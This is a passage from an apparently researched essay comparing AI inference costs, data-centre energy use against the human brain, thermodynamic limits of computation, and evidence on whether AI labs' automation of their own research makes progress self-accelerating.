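Each agent's hourly cost was lowest at a particular task length, and that lowest cost ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Longer tasks cost far more per hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is about what a human software engineer costs. A 45-minute task would thus cost about $10 and a two-hour task about $240. That is about 25 times the cost for 2.7 times the length, so cost rose faster than the cube of task length near the limit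 of GPT-5's ability. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that part of METR's trend comes from spending that can't continue. His sample was small, and all the models in it are now old. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were only estimates, so he thought the true costs might be several times lower.

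Epoch replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, and that a year later a cheaper model can usually do the same job. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token had become more expensive, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed ability generally falls five- to tenfold a year.

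The price of using the most capable model can rise while the price of any given level of capability falls. For example, the first model to reach a new level might cost three times as much to use as the model that reached the previous level a year earlier, while the price of each level falls fivefold a year.

| Level of ability | Price per job in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reached in year 1 | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
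| First reached in year 2 | – | $3,000 | $600 |
| First reached in year 3 | – | – | $9,000 |

After two years, the price of the best model has risen ninefold, while the price of the first level of ability has fallen to a twenty-fifth of what it was. At Epoch's rates, a new ability that costs ten times too much to be useful becomes affordable in 12 to 17 months. Ord is probably right that practical use will lag behind METR's graph, but the lag need not last long unless the price of new levels rises faster than the price of old ones falls.

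### How fast old abilities become cheaper

Estimates of how fast prices have fallen differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Altman gives a rate of tenfold a year, and his example is the price per token, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. The price per token can mislead about the cost of finished work, because a reasoning model may use many times more tokens on the same question. Epoch AI's review of 2025 reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold over almost two years. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites an Epoch finding that prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, fastest at the highest levels of quality. Epoch now thinks its older data are poor evidence on this, because they don't account for reasoning models and companies may have tuned cheap models to the benchmarks.

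Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared the cost of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens. They found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. They then looked only at open models, which many companies can offer at competing prices, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. That left about a threefold improvement a year from better algorithms. This matches the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency that Forethought uses, although the two figures describe different processes.

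Many of these savings come from distillation, in which a company trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one that can already solve the problem. Models also reason in fewer words than before, and newer chips do more calculations per dollar. Epoch warns that distilled models tend to be brittle outside the tests they do well on, and that models below some size may be too small for general work however well they are trained. Prices may therefore fall more slowly in future, and may already have fallen less for real work than for benchmarks.

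Someone also has to build an expensive model before others can make cheap copies of it. Gundlach and colleagues note that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models, so falling prices for old abilities don't show that the next ability will be cheap to reach.

### Whether the spending can continue

When costs grow exponentially, steady progress needs a budget that keeps multiplying. So far companies have managed this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

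One company can't keep up such growth indefinitely while the world's supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in January 2026 that global AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. A narrower measure in November showed growth of only 2.6-fold over the past year. A company that quadruples its spending every year must therefore take a growing share of the world's chips or pay more for each one.

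OpenAI argues that its spending on compute pays for itself, because better models bring in the money for the next round. It has published graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple every year. Ord believes the figures but doubts that the growth in compute causes the growth in revenue. Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if tripling compute kept tripling revenue while products, competitors and customers changed. He thinks it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford. If so, the graphs show that customers have wanted more AI every year, but not that ten times the compute would have brought ten times the revenue.

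Ben West raised a related argument in the discussion with Ord, though he considered it too simple. If an agent's work is worth what a person would earn for it, a task that takes a person twice as long is worth twice as much. Spending on longer horizons is then worthwhile only while the cost of a task grows no faster than its length, and GPT-5's costs near its limit grew much faster. There is good reason to share West's doubt. An agent that can finish a whole project may be worth more than several agents that each finish a part, because nobody has to check and join the pieces.

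The value of such projects depends on whether agents finish them. In November 2026 Epoch tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on its index, but none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

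## A 20-watt brain and a data centre compared

AI models need electricity as well as money, and energy use can be measured in both brains and machines. A human brain runs on about 20 watts (25 by the earlier estimate of energy per neuron), while the largest data centres draw about a billion. The comparison depends heavily on which energy flows are counted for each. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) argue in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that figures for intelligence per joule are meaningful only when the boundary of the system being measured is explicit.

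### Power at three boundaries

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. Colossus 2, which led in September, had 946 MW. At 20 watts per brain, these capacities equal the power use of 52 million and 47 million brains, though sites don't always run at full capacity. About 80% of Epoch's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the figure for New Carlisle could be between 37 and 73 million brains.

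The 1,037 MW excludes cooling. Epoch assumes that cooling and power conversion add about 20% at sites run by companies such as Amazon. The 20 watts similarly excludes the heart, lungs and gut that keep a brain alive, and a whole human body uses about 100 watts. The broadest comparison also counts heating, transport and industry, which bring the average American's energy use to about 9,200 watts. For the data centre, it counts the energy in the power plants' fuel, which is roughly twice the electricity they deliver.

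| What each side includes | New Carlisle | One person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment; brain | 1,037 MW | 20 W | 52 million |
| Cooling as well; whole body | 1,244 MW | 100 W | 12 million |
| Fuel for power plants; all energy an American uses | about 2,500 MW | 9,200 W | 270,000 |

None of these ratios compares amounts of thinking. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes that AI chips manage about 10^12 FLOP per joule in real use and that a brain performs 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second. On those figures, New Carlisle performs as many operations per second as 10,000 to a million brains, while using as much power as 52 million. Data centres also rank differently by power than by computing capacity. In November, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest by computing capacity.

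US data centres drew about 21 gigawatts (GW) on average in 2024, less than the roughly 34 GW that Americans get from food. This figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate that data centres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) that year, and from NS Energy, which gives the American share as 45%, or 187 TWh. Lloyd and Reilly (2025) write in *Natural Intelligence* that US data centres use about half a terawatt, ten times the energy that Americans get from food. That is more than 20 times too high, and would take about all the electricity the United States generates.

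### The energy to raise a person and to train a model

In February 2026, Altman defended AI's electricity use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*. He meant about 20 years of life and the food eaten in that time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

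A body that uses 100 watts for 20 years needs about 17.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy from food, of which the brain uses about 3.5 MWh. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), about 17,700 times the body's total. Epoch started with 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. It multiplied the chips' maximum energy use by 2.03 to include other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three quarters because chips rarely draw full power throughout training. The number of chip-hours comes largely from vague public statements by xAI, so the estimate could be substantially wrong.

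Smaller models take far less energy to train. Olin-Ammentorp (2025) finds in *More than MACs* that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as 25 years of human life.

The Grok 4 figure covers only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final runs use less than a quarter of the research computing at the three AI companies with estimates, while experiments and abandoned models use much of the rest. If xAI is similar, developing Grok 4 took as much energy as the food for more than 70,000 upbringings. But people also use energy for things other than food. At the average American rate of energy use, 20 years of life takes 1.6 GWh, so the final run equals only about 190 upbringings, or 380 if the fuel used to generate its electricity is counted. Altman's comparison therefore favours AI much more if it includes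 all the energy people use, although he mentioned only food.

As Moravec saw, a company can spread the energy used in training over many copies of a model, which changes the comparison more than any of these adjustments. Counting only the food energy needed to raise a person, training Grok 4 breaks even once 17,700 copies each do one person's work. If the company replaces the model after a year, while a person works for 40, the number rises to about 700,000. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Spread over that many people, the 310 GWh used to train Grok 4 would come to 0.31 kilowatt-hours each, which a human body uses in about three hours.

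The human total depends on whether it includes evolution. In a comment on the essay *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, one reader argued that high intelligence can't require more than about 3 MWh of training, because a gifted 20-year-old's brain has used no more. Another objected that a baby starts with about 700 megabytes of DNA, the product of millions of years of selection. If life captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, as Lloyd and Reilly estimate, evolution has consumed at least 10^31 joules, about 10^16 times the energy used to train Grok 4. Most of that went to bacteria, plants and other life, and nobody knows what share to assign to the human brain.

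AI also depends on evolution, since people designed the models and wrote most of the text they learn from. Counting evolution's energy only on the human side would therefore again draw the boundaries differently for the two sides. That energy has already been used, so it doesn't affect a choice between training another model and training another doctor.

### Energy per word

People speak at about 200 words a minute, and a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules in the time it takes to say one word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this figure with published measurements of 12 language models running on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, assuming two tokens per word. The models used less energy per word than the brain did (p < 0.001).

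This result depends on several assumptions. It attributes all of the brain's energy use to speech, though a speaker's brain is also seeing, hearing and regulating the body. Olin-Ammentorp argues that these processes are not optional. The rest of the body is not optional either, and including it would raise the human figure to 30 joules. If the machine measurements cover only the chips, adding Epoch's allowances for other hardware and cooling would raise them about 2.4-fold.

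The models also need many users at once. For every token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which often takes more energy than the arithmetic. Engineers spread this cost by batching, or answering many requests together. If fetching takes *k* joules and the arithmetic for each request takes *m*, then with *b* requests in a batch the energy per token is roughly

E = (mb + k)/b

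If *k* is 100 joules and *m* is 1 joule, each token takes 101 joules with one user and 2 joules with 100 users. Larger batches save energy but make each user wait longer. A brain serves only one person and needs no batching, partly because it stores its connection strengths in the synapses that use them. A language model in a household robot might lose most of the advantage it has in a data centre.

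Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, counting the whole system and a share of the energy for developing the model. This is 2,160 joules, as much as a brain uses in 108 seconds or the whole body uses in 22 seconds. A person can say about 360 words in 108 seconds but can hardly write a careful paragraph.

Harder work takes more energy for both brains and machines. Someone who writes 1,000 finished words in eight hours uses 576 joules of brain energy per word, almost 100 times as much as in conversation. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that AI agents and advanced reasoning models can use hundreds or even thousands of times more electricity per query than simple chatbots. A thousand times 0.6 watt-hours would run a brain for 30 hours or a body for six. An agent that used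 this much would use less energy than a person on a job that takes the person a week, if it did the job properly, but more on one that takes an hour.

### The least energy that a bit can take

A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to 0 whether the cell held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states become one, and the laws of thermodynamics require the lost information to leave as heat. The Landauer limit on that heat depends only on the temperature:

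E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

The limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which never discards information, could in principle use less energy. Takahashi and Hayashi add that a machine can also seem to use less than the limit by drawing on blank memory that someone else prepared. Over repeated use, the machine must erase its memory or obtain more, and the total should include the energy for that.

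How close a brain comes to the limit depends on what counts as one of its operations, so the table divides 20 watts by four different operation counts.

| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Joules per operation | Times the limit for one bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing, once a second on average | 10^11 | 2 × 10^-10 | 70 billion |
| A signal reaching a synapse (Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate) | 7 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^-13 | 100 million |
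| Central estimate in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 2 × 10^-15 | 700,000 |
| Release or binding of a neurotransmitter molecule (Lloyd and Reilly) | 10^19 | 2 × 10^-18 | 700 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of 100 million, although they describe the same brain. The lower rows aren't necessarily more accurate. A synapse releases thousands of molecules to send one signal, and counting each molecule as useful work, rather than as repetition, makes the brain look efficient. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) records the physicist Jess Riedel's view that the brain's computation is very unlikely to be near the limit.

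Chips have the same problem. At 10^12 FLOP per joule, each FLOP uses about 300 million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. But multiplying two 16-bit numbers and discarding them erases 32 bits, so the chip uses about 10 million times the minimum energy for that operation.

Whether brains or chips are more efficient also depends on how the brain's operations are counted. Olin-Ammentorp's count of synaptic operations puts the brain at 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in that comparison fall short of the lower figure, but some that use low-precision numbers reach or exceed it. Under the broader count in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, the brain is 50 to 5,000 times as efficient as a chip in real use.

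### What energy use implies about AI

The physicist Lawrence Krauss used an energy comparison to argue that thinking computers were far off. He estimated that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, while a brain uses 10 watts. Closing this trillionfold gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or 120 years at one doubling every three years.

Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, replied that efficiency had been doubling about every 1.6 years, which alone would cut the wait to 63 years. His more important objection was that Krauss must have assumed a brain that performs unusually many operations per second. Assuming a number of operations and then calculating the energy, Sandberg wrote, "will give you any answer you want". At about 25 nanojoules per operation, the average for computers then in use, 10 terawatts supports 4 × 10^20 operations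 per second. The median of the estimates that AI Impacts had collected was 10^18. Graphics chips of the time used one nanojoule per FLOP, so 10^18 operations per second would take a gigawatt, a ten-thousandth of what Krauss claimed. At the 2026 figure of 10^12 FLOP per joule, it takes one megawatt.

Sandberg notes that if the average neuron fired more than about three times a second, the firing would take more energy than the whole brain uses. The brain has enough energy to keep no more than about 1% of its neurons active at once, so it probably represents each idea with a small fraction of them.

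It is a much weaker guide to what a machine would need, partly because a machine doesn't have to copy everything a brain does. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of a neuron, which follows the electrical currents in detail, takes about 1,200 FLOP per simulated millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's simpler model takes 13. Running the detailed model at every synapse of 100 billion neurons, with 8,000 synapses each, would take about 960 MW at 2026 efficiency, nearly all of New Carlisle's power. The simpler model would take about 10 MW. A machine that produced the same thoughts without imitating synapses might need much less power than that.

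Sandberg's other example is sorting a list of a thousand items. A person needs about an hour, during which the brain uses 72,000 joules. A computer might need 100,000 operations, which would use 0.0025 joules at Sandberg's figure of 25 nanojoules each. The brain contains enough fast circuitry to sort the list quickly, but a person can't use it for sorting and has to move the items one by one. Energy per operation is a poor guide to energy per task when the two systems need such different numbers of operations.

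Sandberg concludes that the brain's energy use proves only that a system that efficient can exist. Machines might need far more energy or far less to do the same tasks. A high estimate of AI's energy needs is therefore a poor reason to feel safe from AI, because a better method could make the estimate irrelevant. But given the same uncertainty, his argument is no reason to expect an energy-efficient machine soon either.

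### Cannell's case that machines have little room to improve

Yudkowsky has argued that brains use about a million times more energy than physics requires, which would leave machines much room to improve after they match people. In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell argues that the gap is small. If he is right, engineers will have made most of the possible improvements by the time they match the brain, leaving little room for a sudden intelligence explosion.

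Cannell replaces the Landauer limit with a stricter minimum for practical machines:

- **Reliability.** He argues that a switch running at the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, is no better than a coin toss. A dependable one needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times as much.
- **Wiring.** Brains and chips consist mostly of wires, and an ordinary wire loses energy over every nanometre. By his estimate, the brain's wiring needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
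- **Synapses.** He treats a synapse as a device that multiplies two signals, and calculates that this takes about 100,000 charged particles at 8-bit precision. For all the brain's synapses, that adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times the sum of these minimums. By similar reasoning, the graphics chips of 2021 used 10 to 100 times their practical minimum. Brains are about a million times slower than chips, but he thinks this saves energy. Hardware as efficient as a brain would need 10 watts at the brain's speed and 10 MW at a million times that speed.

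*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* objects that these are limits of engineering, not physics. A machine can recover much of the energy that represents a bit, so even a very reliable erasure needs to release only the Landauer minimum. Cannell's 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, but a digital one could in principle take 0.32. Moving information has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Superconducting wires already exist, although they need to be very cold.

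Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers and should say so more consistently, and added that almost nobody was working on reversible ones. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast about the next few years, but a much weaker one for judging what highly capable machines could eventually build, the subject of Yudkowsky's larger estimate. Cannell also accepts that his case against large gains from better software is "softer and less quantitative", and better software could reduce the energy per task on the same chips.

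Even if Cannell is right about hardware, his limit applies to energy per calculation, so a machine can still do more than a brain by using more energy. Unlike a brain, a data centre doesn't have to fit through a birth canal, grow from food or cool itself with blood. With hardware only as efficient as a brain, the New Carlisle data centre could run about 100 minds, each a million times faster than a person.

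One critic told Cannell that people could just make more graphics chips. He answered that this takes time, since Nvidia was not yet making a million of its best chips a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost three years. This supports Cannell's argument against a takeoff within days, but three years is very short compared with the roughly three million years that hominid brains took to triple in size.

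### Electricity as a small part of the bill

A common reply to energy arguments is that electricity is cheap, and a computer far less efficient than a brain could indeed run on less than the hourly minimum wage in many rich countries. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the efficiency gap at 50 to 5,000 times. Since a brain uses about 20 watts, such a computer would draw 1 to 100 kilowatts, which costs between 8 cents and $8 an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. One reader of the essay on why a singularity may never happen wrote that even a computer 10,000 times less efficient than a brain would have electricity bills below the minimum wage in many countries. That figure is a little too high, because the computer would draw 200 kilowatts and cost $16 an hour, more than the minimum wage almost anywhere.

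Training costs follow the same pattern. Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million and assumes electricity prices of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the 310 GWh used for training costs $25 million to $62 million, or 5–13% of the total. By contrast, food is the main resource an animal needs, so doubling the energy its brain uses would matter much more to a gorilla than doubling a chip's energy use would to an AI company.

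### What holds data centres back

Even cheap electricity can be hard to get in one place at short notice. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the main bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory closely together. Several of these are ordinary industrial goods whose makers did not expect demand to rise so fast.

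Many AI companies avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days this way. But gas turbines are now scarce too, and the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* notes that many on-site gas projects are still at an early stage. Data centres could also help by using less power when demand peaks. Cutting their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all at peak times, could free up 76 GW of capacity on the American grid, but this is technically difficult, particularly during training, which needs steady power.

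Memory limits machines in a way it does not limit brains. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the synapses of one brain store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the AI chip with the most memory in the comparison held 0.288 terabytes. Cannell calculated that a 2021 graphics chip had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory it needed. Holding the network would take about 1,000 chips, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once. This is the reason for batching, and it helps explain why a shortage of memory chips can delay a data centre that has all the processors it needs.

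Cooling and power conversion together take only 17% of a site's power, by the multipliers Epoch used for Grok 4, while the AI chips take 41% and other hardware 42%. Cooling matters more as a limit on how tightly engineers can pack the chips. Eco-Business reports that by 2027 a single server rack, about the size of a fridge, could have the same peak power demand as 65 households. Air can't easily carry away that much heat, so modern sites pump liquid through metal plates beside the chips, much as blood cools a brain.

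Forecasts differ in how much these bottlenecks will slow growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. That is growth of 14% a year, slightly slower than the 17% in 2025, and equals an average of 108 GW for all the world's data centres in 2030. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues. The two forecasts differ even after allowing for the fact that capacity is always higher than average use, because the IEA's figure also covers other countries and all non-AI computing.

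Epoch's list of sites under construction partly supports the slower forecast. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's present size would give about 3,600 MW by then. Companies could still close the gap by enlarging their plans or starting new sites soon, if they can get the turbines, transformers and chips.

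## AI laboratories automating their own research

An AI company that can't get more chips or turbines can still try to get more ability out of the chips it has. Until recently, people did nearly all the research this takes, but AI systems now do part of it. Researchers can therefore start to measure whether machine intelligence can lower its own cost, which Good and Vinge could only guess at.

### How better AI can lead to cheaper AI

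Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this process as a loop. It turns on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The loop has four steps:

1. Better AI does more research, by writing code, proposing experiments and analysing results.
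2. More research raises algorithmic efficiency.
3. Higher efficiency produces better AI from the same chips, which can then do still more research.
4. Each further gain takes more research than the last, as Hanson expected.

Progress speeds up by itself only if the third step outweighs the fourth. This requires the returns parameter, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, to be above 1. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that doubling efficiency doubles the research done per month, and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

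With a returns parameter of 2, cumulative research has to grow only 1.41-fold for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling then takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing the research works twice as fast, so it takes 71% of the time. With a parameter of 0.5, cumulative research has to grow fourfold, so each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before and twice as long.

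| Returns parameter | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 31 years |

A parameter below 1 still allows a burst of progress. If AI suddenly made research ten times as fast, the first four doublings in the last row would take 18 months in total instead of 15 years. The fifth alone would take another 19 months.

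Ord writes the returns parameter as λ/β, where λ is how much research output rises when more researchers work at the same time, allowing for duplicated work, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the parameter is 1.2. Progress accelerates in this model whenever λ is larger than β.

### Estimates on both sides of 1

If research input and efficiency both grow steadily, the returns parameter equals the number of times efficiency doubles each year divided by the number of times research input doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input has tripled each year, because staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. The estimates they collect of efficiency growth vary much more. The table shows the returns parameter that each estimate implies if research input triples yearly.

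| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Implied returns parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pre-training, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, which is exactly on the border. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more pessimistic. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But ideas can get harder to find while the returns parameter stays above 1, as with computer chips.

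### Many more researchers with the same chips

The case for a very fast loop starts from the fact that programs are easy to copy. Tom Davidson of Forethought says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps fewer than a hundred top researchers drive today's biggest advances in AI. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which automated researchers outnumber a leading laboratory's human researchers by more than 100,000 to one and might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year.

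All these researchers would have to share the laboratory's chips. In 2024, experiments took about 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development. If each idea needs a long test on scarce chips, extra researchers will mostly wait in a queue.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much the estimated returns to AI research depend on the contribution of compute. Its figures correspond to yearly growth of about 2.3-fold in research labour, 3.7-fold in compute and 3-fold in efficiency. If labour alone produced the progress, the returns parameter would be 1.3. If compute contributes two thirds and labour one third, the parameter is just under 1 when both grow, but only about 0.3 when AI multiplies the labour and compute stays fixed.

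That calculation assumes that labour and compute substitute for each other moderately well. With the same weights, Kording and Marinescu's formula gives very different results for other elasticities of substitution.

| Elasticity | Research output with 1,000 times the researchers | With 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
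| 2 (good substitutes) | 126 times | about 112,000 times |

Researchers can save some compute by choosing better experiments, catching mistakes before a run starts and trying ideas on small models first. Anthropic has some evidence that AI can help choose experiments. It compared research decisions by people and by Claude, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. This is the company's own test, and it doesn't show how many chip-hours the better decisions would save.

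Small experiments also have limits. In the table of efficiency estimates, gains are larger for the largest models, which suggests that some improvements work well only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, ability can't exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become. But researchers may have found mostly large-scale improvements because they expected more compute every year and looked for ways to use it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different improvements.

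Direct evidence is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how laboratories responded to changes in their prices, but the results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

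### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

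Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and says its own models made the ratings. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its staff, so outsiders may soon be able to check such figures.

The share of work that Claude leads, 26%, doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did that work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic says it has run into this limit, because Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

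Anthropic also reported, in a safety document published with a new model, that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. This finding is consistent with the index, but also with a smaller acceleration.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. A chart in OpenAI's report, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows the median researcher's daily AI spending rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Spending reflects how much OpenAI's researchers use AI, but does not measure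 how much faster they make discoveries.

| Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of AI research work | Anthropic |
| About 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Eight times as many lines of code merged per engineer as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Fourfold gain in productivity | Anthropic's staff, in a survey |
| No sustained twofold acceleration | Anthropic |
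| Automated research intern | OpenAI |
| Coding agents' share of research compute up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Gain in productivity of 1.4- to 2-fold | Technical workers, in a METR survey |

Every figure in the table is self-reported. Survey answers are especially unreliable because people judge their own speed badly. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's earlier difficulty getting well-calibrated answers to similar questions.

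METR has also tested the cost of AI research, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, but considers this estimate very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. At the estimated cost of human work, $10,000 would have paid for a gain of about 4%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the agents made only small contributions.

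The test may have been hard for the agents because people had already found 78 improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that can quickly pick the apples on the low branches but can't reach the rest. An agent that does well on a neglected program may therefore add little to one that experts have worked on for years.

### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent observed

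Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into one estimate of the loop's strength. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates without extra people or chips if the product is above 1:

- **The returns parameter**, which they set at 1.
- **The gain in ability from higher efficiency.** They use 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
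- **The gain in research from higher ability**, which is the most uncertain of the three.

Given the first two values, the third must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A new model that scores one point higher would have to make the laboratory's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding agents had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point added 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The loop's strength is then about 0.56. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

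The fourfold figure is probably too high. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, each point added only about 4%. But the 9% implied by a fourfold gain is an average over 16 points, and the newest models may add more than the older ones did. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added 19%, which is above the threshold.

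The threshold is uncertain. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, the returns parameter is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the observed 9% would exceed it. If efficiency has grown only 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is about 42%.

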